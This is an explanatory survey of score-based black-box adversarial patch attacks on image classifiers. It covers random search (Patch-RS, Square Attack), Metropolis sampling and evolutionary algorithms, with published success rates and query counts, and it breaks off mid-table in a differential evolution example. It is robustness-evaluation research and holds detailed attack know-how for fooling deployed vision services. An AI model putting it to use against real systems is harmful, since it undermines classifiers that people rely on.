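# Evolutionary and random-search optimization of adversarial patches from a classifier's confidence scores

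## Searching for a patch when only the classifier's scores are visible

An adversarial patch is a small block of pixels that makes an image classifier give the wrong answer when placed over part of an image. The classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, scores the image for each class in a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring class. Anyone who can send images to the classifier and read the scores can look for a patch by trial and error, changing the patch and keeping each change that moves the scores toward a wrong answer. Random search and evolutionary algorithms are systematic ways of doing this.

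Most published measurements concern ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, so a classifier gives each image 1,000 scores. The scores are either raw numbers, called logits, or probabilities that add up to one, which the softmax function computes from the logits.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a printed sticker. The ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was a universal patch, a single pattern meant to work anywhere in any image. Brown and colleagues made it by gradient descent over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. Fooling a classifier is easier with an image-specific patch, because the tester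 optimizes its content and position for only one image. Brown and colleagues noted that their universal patch had to be much larger than the change that fools a classifier on a single image, though the attacks they compared also differed in goal and level of access. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) used image-specific patches because they are the stronger attack.

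The toaster sticker was also a targeted attack, since it sought one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack is much easier because any wrong label will do. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds with Patch-RS, a random search over patch content and position. Against a VGG classifier, the untargeted attack succeeded on 87.8% of images and the targeted attack on 72.7%, even though the targeted attack used a patch with four times the area and could send the classifier five times as many images. According to *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), targeted attacks may be harder because a patch can cause some wrong answer just by hiding part of the object, but has to add evidence for a class to produce that class as the answer. The paper's single-colour patches, which add almost no such evidence, did badly as targeted attacks.

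### What the tester can see

With white-box access, the tester knows the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which show for every pixel at once how a small change in its colour would alter the scores. With score-based black-box access, the tester sees only the scores. Each trial shows how much one candidate patch raised or lowered the true class's score, so the tester has to find helpful changes by trial and error.

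Without access to gradients, Patch-RS succeeded less often than the white-box attack of Rao and colleagues in tests by Croce and colleagues. With untargeted 20×20 patches, the white-box attack succeeded on 98.3% of images against VGG and 82.2% against a ResNet, another standard network, while Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% and 79.5%. The gap was far wider for targeted 40×40 patches, with the white-box attack succeeding on 94.8% of images against the ResNet and Patch-RS on 55.6%.

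Some services return only the winning label. Attacks on them are called "decision-based", and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe them as typically less efficient and less successful than attacks that use scores. This is because the label stays the same until the attack succeeds, so the attacker cannot tell a change that brought the classifier close to an error from one that did nothing.

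Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, tested Patch-RS without the classifier's scores, using crude substitutes derived from its labels. On ResNet-152, the attack succeeded on 55.4% of images untargeted and 0.1% targeted. The untargeted patches covered 10% of the image, more than twelve times the area Croce and colleagues had used to reach 79.5% on a smaller ResNet. Chen and colleagues also ran a different attack that used only labels, and it succeeded on every image. It pasted in part of a photograph of another class, then used differential evolution, a population method, to shrink the pasted area for as long as the wrong label held. The average patch still covered 10% of the image.

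### The problem in symbols

Let $x$ be an image of height $H$ and width $W$ with three colour channels, all values lying between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be its true class and $f_r(x)$ the classifier's score for class $r$. Two unknowns describe a patch. The mask $M$ has the value 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ holds the new pixel values. The patched image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta,$$

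where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The tester looks for

$$\min_{M,\,\delta}\; L\big(f(\tilde{x})\big)\quad\text{with } \delta\in[0,1] \text{ and } M \text{ an } s\times s \text{ square inside the image.}$$

The loss $L$ is a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to the error the attacker wants. Only the patch's area is limited, so it can use any colours and doesn't have to be inconspicuous.

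Rao and colleagues kept the patch out of the centre of the image so that it could not cover the object, whereas Croce and colleagues allowed any position inside the frame. When any position is allowed, the success rate may include images on which the patch worked partly by hiding the object.

A patch's position and content have to be chosen together. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ready-made universal patches across ImageNet images on a grid with a step of two pixels. A 50×50 patch called "Plate" fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of images at random positions, but on 84% of images there was at least one position where it worked. For a patch called "Electric Guitar" the figures were 32% and 94%. Electric Guitar did worse than Plate at random positions but better at the best position for each image, so a tester who chose the content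 before searching for a position could have chosen the wrong patch. The high figures come from trying thousands of positions per image, which is more than many searches can test.

### What to minimize

For untargeted attacks Croce and colleagues minimize the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = f_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{r\neq y} f_r(\tilde{x}).$$

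The margin loss is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a search can minimize it and stop once it falls below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, counts an attack as successful if it finds an image with a loss below zero within its query limit. The scores in the formula may be logits or probabilities. A difference of two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tester who receives all the probabilities can recover the logit margin, apart from rounding. Javeri and colleagues instead define the loss as the gap between the largest and second-largest probability. That gap is never negative, so a tester who uses it must check the label separately.

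A simpler loss is the plain probability of the true class. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, minimize it in an attack that places thin coloured bars over the image. This loss and the margin loss can rank patches differently. Suppose one patch leaves the true class at 0.50 and its strongest rival at 0.45, and another leaves the true class at 0.40 with no rival above 0.10. The second patch scores better on plain probability, but the first scores better on margin loss because it is much closer to causing an error. The plain probability also has no fixed threshold for success, since a class with a probability of 0.3 may or may not be the top prediction. Gupta and colleagues still used it to fool ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images at a nominal coverage of 2%. The ablations they list vary the shape, colour and number of trial bars but not the loss, so it is unknown how much a margin loss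 would have changed the results.

For a target class $t$, Croce and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss,

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -f_t(\tilde{x}) + \log\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\tilde{x})},$$

with $f$ standing for logits. This is the same as $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. It rewards relative gains: raising $p_t$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. That matters to methods that use the size of a change, such as gradient estimation or the reinforcement learning in *PatchAttack*, whose reward contains $\log p_t$. It makes no difference to a random search that only asks which of two candidates has the lower loss, because $-p_t$, which Gupta and colleagues minimize, puts any two candidates in the same order. Once the loss is below about 0.69 the target class holds more than half the probability and must be the answer. Above that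 value, the tester has to look at the label.

### The size of the search

ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224×224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. A 20×20 patch has 400 pixels, so its coverage, the share of the image's pixels that the attack changes, is 0.8%. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attack has 1,200 numbers to choose. The patch's top-left corner can be in any of 205 columns (224 − 20 + 1) and 205 rows, which gives 42,025 possible positions.

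| Patch | Coverage | Colour values | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.2% | 300 | 46,225 |
| 20×20 | 0.8% | 1,200 | 42,025 |
| 40×40 | 3.2% | 4,800 | 34,225 |
| 50×50 | 5.0% | 7,500 | 30,625 |

(Kimhi and colleagues describe a 10×10 patch as covering barely 2% of the image, which is ten times too much.)

With the usual 256 levels per colour value, a 20×20 patch can have about $10^{2890}$ different contents at each position. Published tests commonly limit a search to 10,000 trials per image, which is too few to try even one fixed patch at every position. A search can succeed only because a great many patches fool the classifier and the search needs to find just one of them.

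A gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but a patch can only move by whole pixels because its mask is 0 or 1 at each pixel. Even Rao and colleagues, who had gradients for the colours, moved their patch by trial. At each step they shifted it a few pixels up, down, left and right, ran the classifier on each version, and kept the shift that most harmed the classifier's performance, if any did. A variant that needed fewer classifier runs tried a single random direction. Random search can treat position and colour in the same way because, as Croce and colleagues point out, it only has to propose candidates that obey the constraints. The case for doing without gradients is stronger when the tester also chooses the number and outline of the patches. Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, call that choice combinatorial and use evolutionary methods throughout.

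A tester could instead estimate the gradient from scores. Slightly changing each of the 1,200 colour values in turn would take 1,201 trials for one estimate. Estimates from a few random directions take fewer trials but are noisy. When Croce and colleagues replaced the real gradients in Rao and colleagues' attack with estimated ones, its success rate on VGG with 20×20 patches fell from 98.3% to 55.1%. Random search achieved 87.8% with the same limit of 10,000 trials.

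### Counting queries and successes

A query sends one image to the classifier and returns its scores. The query budget is the largest number of queries allowed per attacked image. Authors count queries differently, but most report the same few measures. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack gets the classifier to misclassify within the budget, or to assign to the target class in a targeted attack. Some tables instead give robust error, which also counts the images the classifier got wrong before the attack. If a classifier is right on 75% of clean images and the attack succeeds on 80% of those, the robust error is 85%.

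Mean queries are the average per image, and papers usually count each failure as using the full budget. Otherwise, an attack that solved only the easy images would look efficient. Under this rule, failures can make up most of the mean. Patch-RS needed 2,160 queries on average for 20×20 patches on VGG, with a median of 429. If the 12.2% of images on which it failed each counted as 10,000 queries, they account for 1,220 of the 2,160, and the successful attacks took about 1,070 on average. The mean also depends on the budget. Gupta and colleagues report 1,045 mean queries for their attack on ResNet-50 with a budget of 5,000 and 1,469 with a budget of 10,000, at the same nominal coverage of 1%.

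The median, the number of queries within which half the attacks succeed, shows the typical case better. If fewer than half succeed, the median equals the query budget and is no longer informative. This happened with the estimated-gradient attack on the ResNet, which had a success rate of 40.6% and a median of 10,000 queries.

The number of queries serves as a proxy for the time and money a search takes. Each query takes time, a commercial service may charge for it, and many services limit the query rate. On the tester's own hardware, the search itself can take longer than the queries. Gupta and colleagues ran *IMPACT* and Patch-RS on the same graphics processor and found that *IMPACT* needed fewer queries on average (839 against 1,557) but took 22.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 seconds for Patch-RS.

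### Why testers search without gradients

The most obvious reason to search using only scores is that the tester has no access to the model's weights. Companies offer image recognition as an online service and keep the weights private, so an outside tester can only send images and read the results.

Testers who own the model sometimes use these searches too. Croce and colleagues examined two classifiers for handwritten digits that run an optimization for every prediction, with 50 gradient steps and 1,000 repetitions. Computing gradients through the whole process takes too much computation. Earlier black-box attacks that changed 12 pixels had produced a robust error of at most 31% on one of the classifiers. Random search raised it to 55% on 100 test images, which showed that the classifier was considerably weaker than its published evaluation had suggested.

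Random search can also outperform gradient-based attacks when gradients are available. When Croce and colleagues let attacks change any 50 pixels of an ImageNet image, random search raised VGG's robust error to 98.2%, while the best white-box attack under the same rule reached 87.0%. They attribute the gap to the discrete choice of pixels, on which gradient methods tend to get stuck. The white-box attack did better with a single square patch, so a tester who has the weights should run both kinds of attack and count an image as robust only if both fail. Random search can also be misled by altered scores. Javeri and colleagues built a wrapper that changes the returned probabilities but keeps the top label, so that the search accepts changes it should reject and rejects changes it should accept.

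## Running a random search over patch content and position

In the earliest black-box patch attack, described in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) covered parts of a photograph with plain rectangles and moved them around until the classifier gave a wrong answer. Later random searches change the patch's colours as well as its position, so a much smaller patch can fool the classifier.

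### Sampling plain rectangles

Fawzi and Frossard used three rectangles and set every pixel inside them to zero. Two opposite corners fix a rectangle, so the attack has 12 coordinates to choose, written together as $\theta$. The search is a random walk known as Metropolis sampling. Each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the coordinates, sends the new image to the classifier, and compares the new rectangles with the old ones by the quantity

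$$\pi(\theta)=\big(1-p_y(\theta)\big)\,e^{-O(\theta)/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $p_y(\theta)$ is the probability of the true class with the rectangles in place, $O(\theta)$ is the number of covered pixels, and $\sigma$ sets the penalty on area. If the new value of $\pi$ is higher, the walk moves to the new rectangles. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. For example, if a step lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.05 and leaves the covered area unchanged, the walk accepts it half the time.

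This rule suited Fawzi and Frossard because they wanted a varied sample of failures. They ran 1,000 steps per image against VGG-Face, a face recognizer, and found that a fairly small box over the nose often changed the predicted person. They report $\sigma$ as 2,000 in their area penalty, so $\sigma^2$ is four million, and covering all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image would lower $\pi$ by only about 1%. Either they misprinted a constant or the penalty had almost no effect.

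In *PatchAttack*, Yang and colleagues ran the method on four ImageNet classifiers. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced their accuracy from around 70–75% to below 1%, but the rectangles covered between 16.6% and 19.8% of the image on average. As a targeted attack with 50,000 queries, it produced the target class on about 23% of images and covered roughly 70% of the image. This version of the attack always takes its full number of samples and then picks the best, so 10,000 is a preset number and doesn't show how early the classifier first gave a wrong answer.

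Yang and colleagues also let the same sampler paste pieces of ready-made textures, in up to ten squares that each covered 4% of the image. Replacing single-colour rectangles with these textures raised targeted success on ResNet-50 from 24.8% to 99.8% and cut average coverage from 69.6% to 10.9%. Their own attack, TPA, picks from the same textures by reinforcement learning. It needed 8,643 queries on average in the targeted case, about 40% fewer than the sampler's 14,345. In the untargeted case, with up to four squares, it needed 1,137, about 68% fewer than the sampler's 3,523.

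### Sparse-RS and Patch-RS

Random search, a technique from 1963, never accepts a worse candidate. It keeps one current solution, proposes a random change, and adopts the change only if the loss falls. Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues first circulated in 2020 and published in 2022, applies this to attacks that may change only part of an image. Its current solution consists of the set $M$ of pixels to change and the list $\Delta$ of their new values. For each query the algorithm takes the original image, writes the proposed values into the proposed pixels, and compares the loss with the best so far:

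$$(M,\Delta)\leftarrow\begin{cases}(M',\Delta') & \text{if } L(M',\Delta')<L(M,\Delta),\\ (M,\Delta) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each candidate starts from the original image, so pixels the patch no longer covers return to their original values. The attack always changes the whole area it is allowed to, on the assumption that a larger change will lead to an error sooner. Patch-RS is the framework's version for one square patch, and other versions change scattered pixels or a thin frame around the image. An untargeted Patch-RS run goes as follows.

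1. Start with a black square and paint 1,000 smaller squares of random size at random places on it. Each has one of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Query the classifier with this patch in the image.
2. For four queries, leave the patch where it is and change its content. Each time, fill a randomly placed square inside the patch with one of the eight colours, and keep the result if the margin loss falls.
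3. For the next query, leave the content alone and shift the patch by a random number of pixels horizontally and vertically. If the shift would carry it over the edge of the image, stop it at the edge. Keep the new position if the margin loss falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares and shifts.
5. Towards the end, when the squares have shrunk to single pixels, change only one colour channel of one pixel at a time.

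The run stops when the margin loss drops below zero or the query budget runs out. Each query tests either new content or a new position, so a good recolouring is never rejected because it was paired with a bad move.

Using only eight colours cuts the number of possible contents of a 20×20 patch from about $10^{2890}$ to $2^{1200}$, or about $10^{361}$. That is still far too many to try, but the search never uses queries on small adjustments of brightness.

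### What Patch-RS takes from Square Attack

Patch-RS takes its content steps from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which addresses a different problem. *Square Attack* may change every pixel of an image, but may alter each colour value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patch-RS reuses its randomly placed squares, extreme values, single colour within each square, and schedule for shrinking the squares.

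Square Attack changes values by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, because successful attacks of this kind usually push nearly every value to its limit. Inside a patch the only limits are 0 and 1, so setting each of the three colour channels to a limit gives the eight colours.

The argument for squares concerns the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a small square window of pixels, and an attacker who doesn't know the filters can produce the largest possible response by changing every pixel in a window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square (or the nearest shape to one) contains the most complete windows. With 36 pixels and 3×3 filters, a 6×6 square contains 16 windows, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 rectangle 10 and a 2×18 strip none. The proof uses these counts to bound the effect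 on the first layer only, so the effect on later layers has to be tested by experiment.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several ways of changing pixels in a random search, using a ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet images and $\epsilon=0.05$. Every variant fooled the classifier on practically every image, so they differed mainly in query count. Changing randomly scattered pixels, each in its own direction, took 401 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels in a square took 153, and giving the whole square one colour change reduced the average to 73. Rectangles with one colour change took 93, so the exact shape matters much less than keeping the changed pixels together and giving them the same colour change.

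The starting point also affects how many queries an attack needs. Square Attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Starting with these instead of random noise cut the median number of queries on ResNet-50 from 26 to 11. On a VGG network the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. Stripes help less in a patch, which covers only a small part of the image, and Patch-RS replaces them with the 1,000 coloured squares. It also adds the position steps and the single-channel steps at the end.

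### The schedule for a 20×20 patch

In Patch-RS, the square covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the patch's area, so its side is $\sqrt{\alpha}\,s$ for a patch of side $s$. In untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries, $\alpha$ starts at 0.4 and halves after 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. Square Attack uses the same schedule without the halving at 500. The largest shift in each direction starts at three quarters of the image's width (168 pixels) and falls linearly to zero. The table gives the values for a 20×20 patch, with sides rounded to the nearest whole pixel as in Square Attack.

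| From query | Side before rounding | Side of the square | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 13 | 168 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9 | 168 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 6 | 167 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 4 | 165 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 3 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2 | 151 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 2 | 134 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 | 1 | 101 |
| 7,000 | – | 1 (one channel) | 50 |
| 10,000 | – | – | 0 |

The halvings at queries 6,000 and 8,000 have no effect here because a square cannot be smaller than one pixel. The single-channel steps fill the second half of the period with 1×1 squares, starting at about query 7,000.

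The first steps make large changes to both content and position. A 13×13 square recolours 169 of the patch's 400 pixels (42%) in one query. A patch in the middle of the image can move 102 pixels before it meets an edge, but the first shifts may be as large as 168 pixels, so more than 60% of the first position proposals push the patch against at least one edge. This bias towards the edges fades as the shifts get smaller.

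Over a full run, one query in five tests a new position, which makes about 2,000 position steps and 8,000 content steps. Many images need far fewer. The median on VGG is 429 queries, by which time the search has tried about 86 shifts and 343 recolourings and the squares are still four pixels wide. Only the harder images reach the single-pixel steps, which fill the last 6,000 queries.

The schedule scales with the query budget. The squares and shifts shrink ten times as fast in a 1,000-query run as in a 10,000-query run, so stopping the longer run after 1,000 queries doesn't show what a 1,000-query attack would achieve. Targeted attacks use gentler settings, with $\alpha$ starting at 0.1 and the patch moving in only one of every ten steps, because they have a larger patch to fill and a larger query budget.

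Some experimental evidence supports shrinking the step size, but Croce and colleagues tested this only in the scattered-pixel version of the attack, not with patches. When they kept the step size constant, small steps still fooled the classifier on most images but took more queries, whereas very large steps lowered the success rate.

### Results with 20×20 patches

Croce and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images on a VGG and a ResNet, with a 20×20 patch and a budget of 10,000 queries. They ran the randomized attacks with five random seeds. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

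| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 55.1% / 5,879 / 7,230 | 40.6% / 6,870 / 10,000 |
| TPA | 46.1% / 6,085 / 8,080 | 49.0% / 5,722 / 5,280 |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter | 82.6% / 2,479 / 514 | 75.3% / 3,290 / 549 |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack | 85.6% / 2,367 / 533 | 78.5% / 2,877 / 458 |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% / 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% / 2,808 / 438 |
| White-box attack | 98.3% | 82.2% |

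The two middle rows use the same position steps as Patch-RS but take their content steps from other attacks. SignHunter sets every value to one of its extremes, flips whole blocks of values, keeps the flips that help, then repeats this with smaller blocks. Croce and colleagues report a single run for this variant, reasoning that SignHunter is deterministic, although the position steps are still random.

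All three random searches did far better than the attacks from outside the framework, and the differences among them are small. Patch-RS beat the Square Attack variant by 2.2 percentage points on VGG and by 1.0 on ResNet. The advantage on ResNet could be chance, because the two attacks' success rates there varied by 1.4 and 1.0 points between seeds. All three variants make large, discrete changes to content and position and keep only the changes that help, which seems to account for most of their gain over earlier attacks.

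Croce and colleagues' figures for TPA come from tests with only one small patch, although Yang and colleagues designed it to place several textured patches one after another. TPA also stops early when it is no longer making progress, so its query counts may be lower than they would be if each failure counted as using the full budget.

The mean query count is 648 higher on the ResNet than on VGG entirely because the attack failed on more images. If failures are again counted at the full budget, successful attacks averaged about 950 queries on the ResNet and about 1,070 on VGG.

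The white-box results help interpret those failures. On VGG, the white-box attack's success rate was 10.5 points higher, so for at least one image in ten, a working 20×20 patch existed and Patch-RS missed it. On the ResNet, the gap was only 2.7 points, which could mean that few of the images Patch-RS failed on have a working patch of this size, or that both attacks miss the same ones. The white-box attack of Rao and colleagues moves its patch only five pixels at a time, so it can miss a good position on the far side of the image.

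### Why estimated gradients did worse

To estimate gradients for the attack of Rao and colleagues, Croce and colleagues draw five random noise patterns $u_1,\dots,u_5$ over the pixels of the patch. They add each pattern to the current image, subtract it, and measure the difference in the loss:

$$g = g_{\text{prev}}+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{L(\tilde{x}+\eta u_j)-L(\tilde{x}-\eta u_j)}{2\eta}\,u_j .$$

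Each pattern takes two queries. The sum starts from the previous estimate $g_{\text{prev}}$, so information builds up over the iterations. The attack then moves every colour value by 0.02 in the direction given by the sign of $g$, and uses one more query to test a five-pixel shift in a random direction. Each iteration takes 11 queries, so a query budget of 10,000 allows about 909 iterations.

This attack uses only five directions to estimate 1,200 unknown values, so many of the signs will be wrong, especially at the start. Its steps are also short. Even if every sign were right, a colour value would need 50 iterations, or 550 queries, to get from 0 to 1, and Patch-RS has already fooled the classifier on more than half the images by then. Moving the patch is just as slow, because crossing the image takes at least 41 successful shifts and only one shift in four goes in any given direction.

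Croce and colleagues tuned the step size, the noise and the number of patterns for the highest final success rate, so careless settings do not explain the weak result. The weak result applies only to this kind of estimator. An estimator with fewer unknowns might do better, for instance by treating each block of pixels as a single unknown.

### Which parts of Patch-RS matter

Croce and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much each new part of Patch-RS contributes, adding the parts separately to the Square Attack variant. On VGG, starting with coloured squares instead of stripes raised the success rate from 85.6% to 87.1% and cut the median number of queries from 533 to 429. The single-channel steps alone raised the success rate only to 85.7%, and both changes together raised it to 87.8%. On the ResNet, the squares added 0.4 percentage points and the single-channel steps added 0.6.

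Most of these effects are no larger than the differences between seeds. A gain of 0.6 points is three images out of 500. The single-channel steps cannot change the median, because more than half the attacks succeed long before query 7,000. A tester with a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 queries could reasonably leave them out if that made the program simpler. The new starting patch is more useful, since it saves queries on easy images as well.

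How often the search moves the patch makes a bigger difference. The table shows Patch-RS with five ratios of position steps to content steps, again with the success rate, mean and median.

| Position : content | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 76.8% / 3,414 / 779 | 72.0% / 3,655 / 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 82.4% / 2,816 / 485 | 75.3% / 3,248 / 443 |
| 1 : 1 | 86.8% / 2,301 / 352 | 79.6% / 2,764 / 316 |
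| 1 : 4 | 87.8% / 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% / 2,808 / 438 |
| 1 : 9 | 87.5% / 2,261 / 542 | 78.4% / 2,961 / 533 |

With equal numbers of position and content steps, the median number of queries is 18% lower on VGG and 28% lower on the ResNet than with the standard ratio of 1:4, and the final success rate is about the same. Position seems to matter most early on, because better colours help little when the patch is in a poor place. Once it is in a good place, further progress has to come from its content. This suggests that a tester with only a few hundred queries should try equal numbers of position and content steps. Croce and colleagues did not test a ratio that changes during the run.

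The attack succeeded on 76.8% of images on VGG even with nine position steps for every content step, which left only 1,000 recolourings in the whole budget. All five ratios include some position steps, so the table doesn't measure how well a patch would do if it stayed where it started. Patch-RS had a higher success rate than the SignHunter and Square Attack variants at every ratio on both networks, which is better evidence for its content steps than the narrow lead at 1:4.

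The row for 1:4 matches the main result exactly, so Croce and colleagues seem to have chosen the ratio on the same images they used for the final comparison. This can make a method look slightly better than it would on new images. Results for the neighbouring ratios differ by about a point at most, so any advantage is small.

### How the search gets stuck

Random search accepts a change only if it lowers the loss by itself. The search gets stuck when every change it can propose raises the loss, even if two or three changes together would lower it.

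This can easily happen with a patch because content and position depend on each other. After a few hundred content steps, the colours suit the patch's current position. If the margin loss there is 0.8, moving the patch might raise it to 1.5, even though 200 more content steps at the new position would bring it below zero. Patch-RS rejects the move after one query, without trying those steps. The better the colours suit the current position, the less likely any move is to lower the loss immediately.

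The shrinking steps make it harder to escape a local minimum late in the run. From query 7,000 on, each content step changes one of 1,200 colour values, and the remaining 3,000 queries include 2,400 such steps. If each step flips a value chosen at random, the search will try about 86% of the possible flips at least once. If none of them helps, the content stays as it is. Recolouring a larger square might still lower the loss, but the schedule no longer includes steps of that size.

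Andriushchenko and colleagues give a theorem that shows what can be expected of random search in general. For a smooth loss $g$, with a total of $T$ steps whose size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$,

$$\min_{t\le T}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ scales the steps, $L$ measures how sharply the gradient can change, and $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ depend on how the algorithm draws its proposals. The right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows, so the search eventually comes close to a point where the gradient is nearly zero. That point can be a poor local minimum where the true class still scores well above the others. The theorem also leaves out the limits on colour values, and it covers a variant of Square Attack in which every pixel changes independently. That variant needed 153 queries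 on average, compared with 73 for the actual attack. There is no comparable guarantee for Patch-RS, which uses whole-pixel shifts and two-valued colours.

The Metropolis walk of Fawzi and Frossard can leave a local minimum because it sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Some later attacks choose the position by simulated annealing, which also accepts worse candidates, but less and less often as the run goes on. Each step to a worse candidate uses a query and loses some progress, so these steps are not worthwhile on the many images that plain random search solves in a few hundred queries, but they may help on the rest.

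A tester can also restart the search from a new random patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image against digit classifiers trained to resist attacks, and counted an image as fooled if any run succeeded. In the patch experiment, Croce and colleagues averaged the success rate over their five seeds. Counting an image as fooled if any of the five runs succeeded would give a success rate at least as high, but would use up to 50,000 queries per image. The difference between the two rates would also help show how many failures were due to bad luck in a single run. The higher rate is more relevant for measuring robustness, since a real attacker could restart too.

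### Patch-RS as a baseline

Patch-RS dates from 2020, and researchers still compare new attacks with it. Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline for *IMPACT* in 2025, and Gupta and colleagues used it for *STROKE* in October 2026. In the main comparison in *STROKE*, with a nominal coverage of 1% and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS had a success rate of 92.4% on VGG-16, 88.2% on ResNet-50 and 86.2% on ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the image into separate 16×16 blocks instead of sliding small filters over it, so the argument about filter windows applies to it only loosely. Patch-RS still did almost as well on it as on ResNet-50.

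Both newer attacks had higher success rates than Patch-RS in this comparison. On ResNet-50, *IMPACT* reached 90.0% and *STROKE* 92.8%. But they can spread their changes over several regions, while Patch-RS is limited to one square, so the comparison does not show which search procedure is better.

Gupta and colleagues give two results for Patch-RS on ResNet-50 at a nominal coverage of 2%. The figures they took from *IMPACT* are a 93.6% success rate and 1,408 mean queries, and their own run gave 92.4% and 1,557. These results differ by 1.2 points and about 150 queries even though the attack and budget were the same, so a new attack that beats a published Patch-RS figure by no more than that may not be any better.

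## Evolving a population of patches

Patch-RS keeps only one patch at a time, so it has no other candidate to continue from when that patch gets stuck. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate patches and make new ones by combining those they already have. If one candidate is in a poor position, others may be in better ones. However, every new candidate requires a query, so a population of 100 uses 100 queries before the algorithm has combined anything.

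Each candidate is a list of numbers. A square patch in a single colour needs five: the x and y coordinates of its top-left corner and its red, green and blue values. More numbers can describe the patch's shape or add a second patch.

The choice of numbers matters because children inherit them in new combinations. Suppose the list contains a width and a height, and the patch may cover at most 400 pixels. Rectangles of 10×40 and 40×10 both obey the limit, but a child that inherits its width from one and its height from the other could measure 40×40, or 1,600 pixels. Storing only the width and computing the height from the allowed area is safer.

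### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm replaces its population once per generation. It first queries the classifier with every candidate and gives each one a fitness score, which is higher the closer the classifier is to making the desired error. It then makes each new candidate in three steps.

1. **Selection:** draw two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be drawn.
2. **Crossover:** for each number in the list, copy the value from one parent or the other.
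3. **Mutation:** with a small probability, change a value by a random amount.

Many versions also copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism, so that the best result so far is never lost.

Crossover works well when different parts of the list contribute separately to the result. If one parent has a good patch on the left of the image and the other has a good patch on the right, a child can have both. It works less well within a single patch. Crossing a red square at (40, 50) with a green one at (150, 120) can produce a red square at (40, 120), a position neither parent had. A tester can avoid this by making each child inherit x and y together, but the colours may still not suit the position.

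Genetic algorithms can also handle choices that have no numerical order. *MEC-Patch* (2026), an attack on visible-light and infrared images, evolves a patch's position, its shape on a dartboard-like grid, and the material of each part. Subtracting one material's label from another's would be meaningless, but a child patch can inherit a material from either parent.

### One step of differential evolution

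Differential evolution does subtract candidates from one another, and it uses the differences to decide how far to move. For each candidate $z$ in the population, it picks three others at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and forms a mutant

$$v = a + F\,(b-c),$$

where the scale factor $F$ is often between 0.5 and 0.8. Crossover then mixes the mutant with $z$. For each position $k$ in the list, the algorithm draws a random number $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and sets

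$$u_k=\begin{cases}v_k & \text{if } r_k<CR,\\ z_k & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $CR$ is the crossover rate. The child $u$ costs one query. It replaces $z$ if its loss is no higher, and otherwise $z$ stays.

The table works through one step for a single-colour 20×20 patch on a 224×224 image, with colours from 0 to 255, $F=0.5$ and $CR=0.7$.

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
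| Current candidate $z$ | 60 | 110 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $a$ | 120 | 80 | 30 | 220 | 60 |
| $b$ | 140 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 10 |
| $c$ | 100 | 130 | 90 | 180 | 70 |
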